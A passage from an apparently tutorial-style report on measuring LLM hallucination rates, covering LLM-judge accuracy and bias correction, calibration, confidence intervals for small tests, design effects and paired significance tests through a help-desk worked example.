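A finer method splits an answer into claims and looks for a passage that supports each one. People or software can do this checking. An entailment classifier is a model, often a small one, trained to decide whether one text follows from another. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the documents, the answer and a definition of hallucination in its prompt. Tamber and colleagues tested both on four sets of human-labelled summaries, including FaithBench. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of hallucinated texts flagged) and specificity (the share of clean texts passed).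 Random guessing would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Checker | Four-set average, by claim | Four-set average, whole summary | FaithBench, by claim | FaithBench, whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (small classifier) | 67.1% | 65.8% | 66.7% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (larger classifier) | 71.2% | 73.5% | 60.1% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 73.0% | 76.6% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
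| o3-mini-high (LLM judge) | 72.1% | 75.0% | 67.4% | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini-high | – | – | – | 84.0% |

Splitting summaries into claims didn't help the LLM judges, although they also used a different prompt for each task. FaithBench is hard by design because it uses articles on which several detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, often disagreed.

Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, shows an LLM judge the human labels for nine other summaries of an article before it labels the tenth. The judge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (87%), an average of 84%. That score leaves out the 151 summaries labelled benign or questionable, a fifth of the set. Because the method needs labelled answers to the same question, it suits a fixed evaluation set, where the team can label old answers and show them to the judge alongside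 each new one.

Newer judges have scored higher on other material. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three models with two human annotators on whether sources supported a claim. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90.2% of claims and with the other on 95.0%. The figures were 82.4% and 94.1% for GPT-5.2, and 80.4% and 90.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The annotators labelled different claims, so a judge's score can move by ten points or more depending on the sample and annotator. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), a model judging answers to questions about a text agreed with people 80.8% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (80.7%).

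A judge can also agree with humans on most answers and still make one kind of error far more often than the other. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. The model missed only 4 of 873 incorrect answers but marked 83 of 980 correct ones as incorrect, often because they were hedged or incomplete. How much such errors affect a measured rate depends on how common hallucinations are.

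### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Let $t$ be the true hallucination rate, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The judge flags a share $s$ of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags a share $1-c$ of the clean ones, so the rate it reports is, on average,

$$p = s\,t + (1-c)(1-t).$$

Collecting the terms in $t$ gives $p = (1-c) + (s+c-1)\,t$, and solving for $t$ gives the correction:

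$$t = \frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

The formula works only if $s+c$ is above 1, meaning the judge does better than chance. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose the help desk's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. A true rate of 24% is measured as $0.80 \times 0.24 + 0.05 \times 0.76 = 23\%$, and a true rate of 6% is measured as 9.5%. The real fall of 18 points shrinks to 13.5 because the judge's errors multiply it by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Youden's J), which is 0.75 here. This judge understates rates above 20%, where missed hallucinations outnumber false alarms, and overstates rates below 20%.

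False alarms matter most when hallucinations are rare. As a judge, GPT-5 mini agrees with people 95% of the time. But with its measured error rates, a true hallucination rate of 6% would appear as about 14%, and more than half of the flagged answers would contain no hallucinations.

### How many human labels the correction needs

The team has to estimate $s$ and $c$ from a calibration set, a sample of answers labelled by both people and the judge. Any error in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate. For $n$ judged answers and a calibration set with $m_H$ hallucinated and $m_C$ clean answers, the standard error in Lee and colleagues' analysis is approximately

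$$\frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + t^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_H} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_C}}.$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the corrected rate, with small adjustments for small samples. In simulations, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored the judge's mistakes almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the mistakes cancelled out.

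Judging more answers shrinks only the first term under the square root. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 needs about 200 calibration labels for an interval under ten points wide, even with unlimited judged answers. They recommend labelling a small pilot sample first to learn whether to label more hallucinated or more clean answers.

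With that many human labels, the team may not need the judge. Suppose people label 200 random answers and the help desk's judge labels 5,000. By the formula, if the true rate is 24%, adding the judge narrows the margin of error from about ±5.9 points to ±5.3. If the true rate is 6%, adding the judge widens the margin from ±3.3 points to ±4.4. An LLM judge therefore becomes less useful as a team reduces hallucinations. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of answers, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

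*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of scarce human labels by estimating $t$, $s$ and $c$ together. It uses the human labels to set plausible ranges for $s$ and $c$, then finds the combination within those ranges that best fits all the labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and a variant that groups answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The method reduces noise but introduces some bias, because the ranges can be wrong.

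### Showing that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to show that its hallucination rate is below a limit, such as 10%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit $\alpha$ on the true rate into a limit on the judge's rate:

$$\alpha' = (1-c) + (s+c-1)\,\alpha$$

For the help desk's judge, a 10% limit on the true hallucination rate becomes a 12.5% limit on the judge's rate. The test then lowers this limit to allow for chance in both the judged answers and the calibration labels. With 2,000 judged answers and calibration labels on 50 hallucinated and 150 clean answers, the judge's rate must be below about 9.5% to keep the risk of passing a version whose true rate is exactly 10% at 5%.

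A version with a true rate of 6% also appears as 9.5%, so it would pass only about half the time. If the team knew $s$ and $c$ exactly, the threshold would be 11.3% and the version would almost always pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate $s$ and $c$ the oracle gap, and more human labels narrow it. They warn against choosing a judge using the same labels that later calibrate it, because the chosen judge then looks better than it is. They also found that methods that adjust human labels without modelling the judge's error rates often had a better chance of certifying a good model.

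### How a new prompt can fool the judge

Lee and colleagues' correction still works when the true rate differs between the calibration set and the test, as long as $s$ and $c$ stay the same, but a new prompt can change them. Suppose the few-shot examples lead version B to cite a help page in every answer, and the judge tends to accept cited claims without checking them. Its sensitivity falls to 0.50 on B's answers, while its specificity stays at 0.95. If B's true hallucination rate is 24%, the same as A's, the judge flags $0.50 \times 0.24 + 0.05 \times 0.76 = 15.8\%$ of B's answers.

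| | True rate | Sensitivity | Judge's rate | Corrected with A's calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 24% | 0.80 | 23% | 24% |
| Version B, if it improved | 6% | 0.80 | 9.5% | 6% |
| Version B, if only its style changed | 24% | 0.50 | 15.8% | 14.4% |

In the last row, the team sees a fall of 7.2 points that didn't happen, and the correction enlarges it to 9.6. Dividing by 0.75 restores a real difference to its full size, but it also magnifies a false one. A bigger evaluation set would not expose the problem, because more tasks make the biased conclusion "more precise rather than less biased" (*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, 2026).

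*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) looked for this effect in six models' answers to questions about invented cities, films and scientists. An automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims under six prompts, and a separate LLM supplied the reference labels. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer's F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was fairly high, at 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, though with only 48 answers per prompt, that spread could be due to chance.

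The matched answers are stronger evidence. Crayton compared 300 pairs of answers from the same model to the same question, one under a neutral prompt and the other under a prompt that expressed confidence. The scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims under the confident prompt. The reference labels gave a difference of 2.3 points, and the true difference could be zero. Measured against those labels, the scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction under both methods. No human checked the reference labels, so these results show that the two automatic methods disagree by an amount that depends on the prompt, but they don't establish which one is right.

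In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) used a firmer reference, software tests, to determine whether coding agents had fixed bugs. Three LLM judges compared 20 pairs of related agent versions. Correcting the judges' verdicts with error rates from the old version raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, partly because the correction also magnifies sampling noise. The judges were more likely to accept a failed fix when it came from a more capable agent. A better help-desk prompt could likewise make the remaining mistakes more convincing, though this study tested coding agents.

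### Calibrate on both versions

The remedy is to have people label answers from each version and to estimate $s$ and $c$ separately for each version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how sharing one calibration set between two models can mislead. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3, entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's.

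Separate calibration avoided the false confidence, but its interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human-labelled rate $\bar y$ and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate on the labelled ones:

$$\hat t = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose people find hallucinations in 20% of the labelled answers, and the judge flags 18% of the same answers and 21% of the full set. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the estimate is $20 + 0.8 \times (21 - 18) = 22.4\%$. If the judge is poor, the method sets $\lambda$ near zero and relies on the human labels. In the biology comparison, PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval (5.9 to 23.7) still missed the true value.

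Fiedler recommends reporting J for each version and the difference between them, with intervals. If J clearly differs, the versions can't share a calibration, but sharing one can still mislead when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

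A small calibration set for each version isn't enough either. When Crayton calibrated with 48 answers per prompt, one corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton recommends labelling the matched answers directly where possible. The help desk has 50 questions and two versions, so two reviewers can label all 100 answers and skip the LLM judge. A team with thousands of answers can draw a random sample of questions and label both versions' answers to them. The sample shouldn't be weighted towards hard cases, because its error rates won't match those of ordinary traffic. On such a sample, Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.669 instead of 0.916.

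### Repeated verdicts and panels of judges

An LLM judge can also give different verdicts when asked the same question again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better, for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the majority verdict from all 50 runs 95% of the time.

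The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so these figures are probably worse than a help desk would see when judging one answer at a time. But the team should still run the judge several times on a sample of answers to see how often its labels change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) suggests also keeping the answers fixed while varying the judge's setup in defensible ways, to see whether the reported result holds.

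Repeating a judge averages out random flips but leaves its consistent mistakes. A panel of different models might seem to fix those, but the models often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 entailment questions, using the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\bar\phi = 0.391$. For $k$ judges, the equivalent number of independent votes is

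$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so they still need human checks.

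The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Tamber and colleagues found something similar on FaithBench, where majority votes reached about 80% and o3-mini-high alone reached 84%. A panel can still be sensible for a team that doesn't know which judge is best, but the team can find out using the human labels it needs for calibration anyway.

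### Hide the version and freeze the judge

Reviewers who know which answers come from the new version may judge those answers more leniently. To blind the reviewers, the team removes version names, shuffles the answers, and hides both the expected result and any automatic labels. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers hid the model names and the judge's scores while they labelled 540 examples for tuning a judge prompt. They labelled another 108 to test the prompt. Reviewers should label the answers before they see the judge's reasoning, since *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) suggests that a model's explanations can sway human adjudicators.

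Blinding reviewers to the prompt version can't hide an answer's style, so if only version B cites help pages, a reviewer will soon recognise its answers. Grading rules that require a supporting passage for every claim reduce how much this can bias the reviewer's judgment.

The team should also freeze the LLM judge's exact model version, prompt and settings before comparing prompt versions, and store every answer. If the provider retires the judge's model, a new judge can then relabel the stored answers from both versions. The judge should be separate from any guardrail, because a guardrail that uses the same detector removes exactly the answers the judge would have flagged.

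Many teams re-run their judge on a fixed set of human-labelled answers to check that it hasn't changed. This is useful for detecting changes in the judge, but Li points out that old answers can't show how it handles a new version's style. A judge can therefore pass the check every week while missing half of version B's hallucinations.

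## What can 10, 50 or 300 answers show about one version?

Even with a perfect judge, the help desk's scores would depend partly on which 50 questions the team drew from the logs. The difference between the rate in a sample and the rate over all the traffic it came from is the sampling error, and with 50 questions it can be large. If only 85% of version B's answers to all customers were hallucination-free, B would still score 47 or better in about one in twenty random sets of 50 questions.

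A confidence interval is a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. Intervals made by a 95% method should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples, and the share that actually do is the method's coverage. The interval allows only for chance in the sample, so it doesn't correct for a biased judge or for test questions that differ from the ones customers ask.

### Intervals for 38 and 47 out of 50

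The textbook interval for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ answers is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. This interval, called the normal approximation or Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. For version B, the interval runs from 87.4% to 100.6%, which is impossible at the upper end because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

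The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate $\theta$ instead of from the observed rate. It includes every $\theta$ that satisfies $|\hat p-\theta| \le z\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$, with $z = 1.96$. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With $h$ for the number of hallucination-free answers, they are:

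$$\frac{h+z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{h(n-h)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

The midpoint is about the hallucination rate the team would get if it added two clean and two hallucinated imaginary answers to the sample. These extra answers matter a lot in a sample of 10 and very little in a sample of 1,000.

The exact or Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible count, and needs no bell curve. The upper end $\theta_U$ is the true rate at which a count of $h$ or lower would have a probability of only 2.5%:

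$$\sum_{k=0}^{h}\binom{n}{k}\theta_U^{\,k}(1-\theta_U)^{n-k}=0.025$$

The lower end is the rate at which a count of $h$ or higher would have that probability. This method's coverage never falls below 95%, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate seems before the test. The prior Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After $h$ clean answers out of $n$, the distribution becomes Beta($1+h$, $1+n-h$), and the interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

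| Method | Version A, 38 of 50 | Version B, 47 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 64.2% to 87.8% | 87.4% to 100.6% |
| Wilson | 62.6% to 85.7% | 83.8% to 97.9% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 61.8% to 86.9% | 83.5% to 98.7% |
| Bayesian, Beta(1, 1) prior | 62.5% to 85.7% | 83.8% to 97.8% |

The last three methods agree to within about a point, so the choice among them hardly matters here. By the Wilson interval, version A's hallucination rate of 24% could really be anything from 14% to 37%, and version B's 6% anything from 2% to 16%. (The overlap between the two is a poor test of whether B is better, because both versions answered the same questions.)

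Halving an interval's margin of error takes about four times as many answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives sample sizes for an interval closely related to the Wilson interval. If the true rate is 90%, a margin of 5 points either way takes 145 answers, and a margin of 2.5 points takes 562.

### Why the usual formula fails on small tests

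The normal approximation is still the most common choice for LLM evaluations that report uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 tests at each rate with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Even at 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. At small sizes, only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage.

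The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all possible rates. The method performs worst when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%, which is where a good assistant should be. For a true rate of 95%, Anglin found coverage of 66% with 20 observations and 40% with 10. Coverage is only 40% with 10 observations because an assistant that is right 95% of the time gets ten out of ten in 60% of tests ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which misses the true rate.

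The zero is an artefact of the formula, which uses the sample to estimate how much answers vary. If every answer in the sample got the same label, the estimated variation is zero, so a rate printed as 0.00 ± 0.00 may just mean that no failures turned up. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that draws new samples from the observed answers, has the same flaw, because resampling ten clean answers can only produce more clean answers.

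Later work supports but refines the warning. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested the intervals at 12 fixed true rates from 2% to 98% and on small samples drawn from real benchmark results. The table shows how often intervals that should contain the true rate 95% of the time actually did.

| Answers | Normal approximation, simulated rates | Normal approximation, real benchmark results | Wilson, simulated rates |
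|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.6% |

Seven of the 12 simulated rates were within ten points of 0% or 100%, which helps explain why the normal approximation did worse on them than on the real results, where it was almost accurate at 100 answers. "A few hundred" is therefore a cautious threshold for rates near the middle, but not for rates near 0% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold, but they avoid naming a cutoff. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to calculate and do no worse on large samples, so nobody needs to decide whether a sample is large enough.

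They recommend the Wilson and Bayesian intervals about equally, but their main simulation gave the Bayesian interval an advantage because it drew the true rates from the same distribution that the interval uses as a prior. When they drew the rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bayesian interval was accurate on average, but its coverage fell to 81% in the worst combination of rate and sample size, compared with 91% for Wilson. Arawjo recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail results, advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 answers, and sets the accompanying software to report no statistics below 15 answers.

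### No hallucinations in 10, 50 or 300 answers

Suppose a test finds no hallucinations at all. If the true hallucination rate is $\theta$ and the answers are independent, the probability of $n$ clean answers in a row is $(1-\theta)^n$. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

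The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Answers, all clean | Upper bound on the hallucination rate | 3/n | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 5% gets this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 60% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 28% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | less than 0.001% |

An assistant that gives ten answers without a hallucination could still hallucinate in a quarter of its answers. After fifty such answers, the team still can't rule out a rate of 5%, which would mean 500 hallucinated answers for every 10,000 customers. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 answers in a row without a hallucination.

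No finite test can therefore show that an assistant is "hallucination-free". The phrase can accurately describe the 50 answers that someone checked, but a careful report would say "no hallucinations in 50 answers, upper 95% bound 5.8%". The true rate may be far below that bound, or even zero, but the test can't show whether it is. If the judge catches only 80% of hallucinations, the 5.8% bound applies to the share of answers it would flag, and the bound on the true rate is $5.8/0.8 = 7.3\%$.

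Some researchers report zeros this way. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark for formatting errors in text written by LLMs, gives one model's failure rate as 0.0% with a Wilson interval up to 2.1%. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which counts how often chatbots show certain behaviours, a zero in 30 trials has an interval up to 11.4%. These upper bounds are a little higher than the table would suggest, because a two-sided interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 50 clean answers, the two-sided upper bound is about 7.1% by either the Wilson or the exact method.

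### A hundred runs, then ten

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), by Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues at the heating and cooling manufacturer Trane Technologies, shows how much the size of a test matters. It compares five prompting methods for reducing hallucinations: redrafting until two successive drafts agree, extracting the facts before writing, giving each subtask to a separate agent, adding descriptions to raw sensor data, and adding a glossary of acronyms. The researchers ran each method 100 times. They then revised every method except the sensor descriptions, which had won every time, and ran each of the five another ten times. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

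| Method | Judged better, first round | 95% interval | Judged better, second round | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrafting | 75 of 100 | 66% to 82% | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Facts first | 34 of 100 | 25% to 44% | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| Separate agents | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Sensor descriptions (unchanged) | 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
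| Glossary | 77 of 100 | 68% to 84% | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

Four scores in the table are 100%, but the lower end of the interval is 96% for a score from 100 runs and only 72% for a score from ten. The rise from 80% to 100% for separate agents is weak evidence of improvement, since a method whose true rate was still 80% would score ten out of ten about one time in nine. Extracting the facts first shows the clearest gain, because its second interval is entirely above its first.

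Freeman and colleagues call the ten-run results provisional and ask for larger batches. But their summary is a little inconsistent, because it describes the gains for redrafting and separate agents as "likely" and attributes the glossary's fall to chance, although all three results come from ten runs.

GPT-5 wrote the answers and also judged whether each method's answer was better than a baseline answer, considering clarity and directness as well as accuracy, so these percentages are not hallucination rates. A method could win with a better-organised answer that contained the same false statements as the baseline. A human reviewer checked 20 of the comparisons for the sensor descriptions and agreed that those answers were more useful, but found the judge somewhat lenient towards wordiness.

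The intervals also apply only to the prompt tested, because every run of a method used the same one. The 100 wins for sensor descriptions all concern a single air-conditioning fault, so they show that the method wins reliably on that fault but are weak evidence about others. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for tests on varied tasks. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models play strategic games, found that allowing for trials that shared a prompt made its intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

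### Many sentences from few documents

The formulas above assume independent answers, but errors cluster within an answer and among questions that depend on the same help page. For groups of $m$ items each, the design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the observed rate:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. As with votes in a panel of judges, the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. The interval widens by a factor of roughly the square root of the design effect.

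A sample of 1,000 sentences, 20 from each of 50 documents, has an effective size of 1,000 if sentences in the same document are no more alike than any others ($\rho = 0$). The effective size falls to 50 if every document is either entirely right or entirely wrong ($\rho = 1$). Even a $\rho$ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.9 and an effective size of about 345.

*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) measured the loss in real text. It compared two ways of drawing about 1,000 sentences from 946 documents to estimate the share of sentences that fell below a score cutoff. Drawing whole documents gave between about a third and two-thirds as much information as drawing sentences individually, depending on the cutoff.

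The size of $\rho$ depends on what the items share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems made by changing details in templates. About three-quarters of the variance came from the templates. The standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Widening them by the square root of the design effect, with $\rho$ estimated from other questions, raised coverage to at least 93%. For programming tasks grouped by software project, $\rho$ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks drawn at random.

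Suppose the help desk's 50 questions depend on ten pages, five questions to a page, with a $\rho$ of 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is about 17. Version B's Wilson interval then widens from 84–98% to 73–99%, with the observed rate kept at 94%. When there are few groups, Anglin recommends also multiplying $n_{\text{eff}}$ by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ is the equivalent of 1.96 in Student's t-distribution for that number of groups. With ten pages, $t$ is 2.26 and the interval becomes 68–99%.

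These adjustments are approximate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a first-order shortcut, and prefers a model in which each group has its own rate. Bowyer and colleagues tested such a Bayesian model on simulated groups of questions. It was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size. With standard errors adjusted for grouping, coverage was still too low on small tests.

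A team that can choose its sample can reduce the margin of error by spreading the sample over more documents. In Anglin's calculations, with a true rate of 90% and a $\rho$ of 0.1, 400 texts give a margin of 4.3 points either way in groups of ten and 9.3 points in groups of 50. If all the questions come from one page, the sample contains no information about how pages differ, and no formula can recover it.

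## Is the new version better than the old one?

The 95% intervals for version A (62.6% to 85.7%) and version B (83.8% to 97.9%) overlap slightly. Requiring no overlap, as many people do, is too strict a test of whether the difference could be chance. For the two true rates to be equal, the sample would have to understate A and overstate B, both by nearly as much as the intervals allow. The test also doesn't account for both versions having answered the same 50 questions. In a paired comparison, the team goes through the questions one by one and records which outcomes changed.

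| | B hallucination-free | B hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| A hallucination-free | 36 | 2 (regressions) |
| A hallucinated | 11 (recoveries) | 1 |

The 37 questions with the same outcome under both versions favour neither. The evidence is in the other 13. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a regression as a recovery, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses the probability of a split at least this lopsided. The chance of two or fewer regressions in 13 changes is

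$$\frac{\binom{13}{0}+\binom{13}{1}+\binom{13}{2}}{2^{13}} = \frac{92}{8192} \approx 0.011.$$

Doubling this, to include equally lopsided splits in A's favour, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided in either direction if the two versions were equally good, not the probability that B is no better. It also doesn't identify which of the three changes made between the versions helped.

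The p-value depends on the number of recoveries and regressions, so the team has to keep the label for every question, not just the totals. Scores of 38 and 47, for example, could come from nine recoveries and no regressions (p = 0.004) or from twelve recoveries and three regressions (p = 0.035).

The exact test is also stricter than necessary. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The rate averaged 2.0% at a nominal 5% level. They recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For the help desk, the mid-p test gives p = 0.013.

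The choice between the usual large-sample test and the exact test matters only when the p-value is near the significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The large-sample test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054, both of which are weak evidence of a difference.

### How big is the difference?

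Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is the starting point for much of the recent work on this question. He recommends subtracting one version's score from the other's on each question and analysing the differences. With $d_i = s_{B,i} - s_{A,i}$ for question $i$ and $\bar d$ for the average, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

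For yes-or-no scores, $d_i$ is 1 for a recovery, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. The help desk's average difference is 18 percentage points with a standard error of 6.8, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 31 points. This interval is rough because the formula is meant for large samples and the test has only 50 questions. B is probably better, but the gain could be modest or very large.

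Pairing makes the interval narrower when both versions tend to fail on the same questions. Here it barely helps, because A's 12 failures and B's three have only one question in common. Treating the two samples as independent would give a standard error of 6.9. Pairing usually helps more. In 40 comparisons of open-weight models, Kotawala found that an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

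Questions that depend on the same help page also tend to change together. Miller handles this by adding up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Suppose the 50 questions come from ten pages, five from each, and ten of the 11 recoveries are on the refunds and storage pages. The other recovery and the two regressions are on three other pages. Accounting for the grouping by page doubles the standard error to 13.4 points, and the interval runs from −8 to 44. B has clearly fixed two pages, but that is weak evidence about the rest. Grouping can have an even larger effect on public benchmarks. For one pair of models 6.6 points apart, Kotawala calculated that detecting the gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for how the gap varied between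 school subjects.

### Scores that are not yes or no

McNemar's test needs two possible outcomes per question. If the team instead scores each answer by its share of supported claims, it can use the paired bootstrap. A program draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, and averages the difference between A's and B's scores on each question drawn. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those averages is the 95% confidence interval, and if it excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

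In Kotawala's simulations, mostly with 500 questions, the method's false-alarm rate stayed within one percentage point of 5%. Arawjo's warning against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 answers still applies to the help desk. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that includes an alternative, the permutation test. This test repeatedly flips the sign of each question's score difference at random, as if someone had swapped the version labels, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. For yes-or-no scores, this amounts to the exact McNemar test.

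### What a small net change can hide

Two versions with nearly equal scores may still behave very differently. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, over at most three rounds. With $R$ for the set of recovered questions and $G$ for the set of regressed ones, they define

$$\text{net change} = |R|-|G|, \qquad \text{churn} = |R|+|G|.$$

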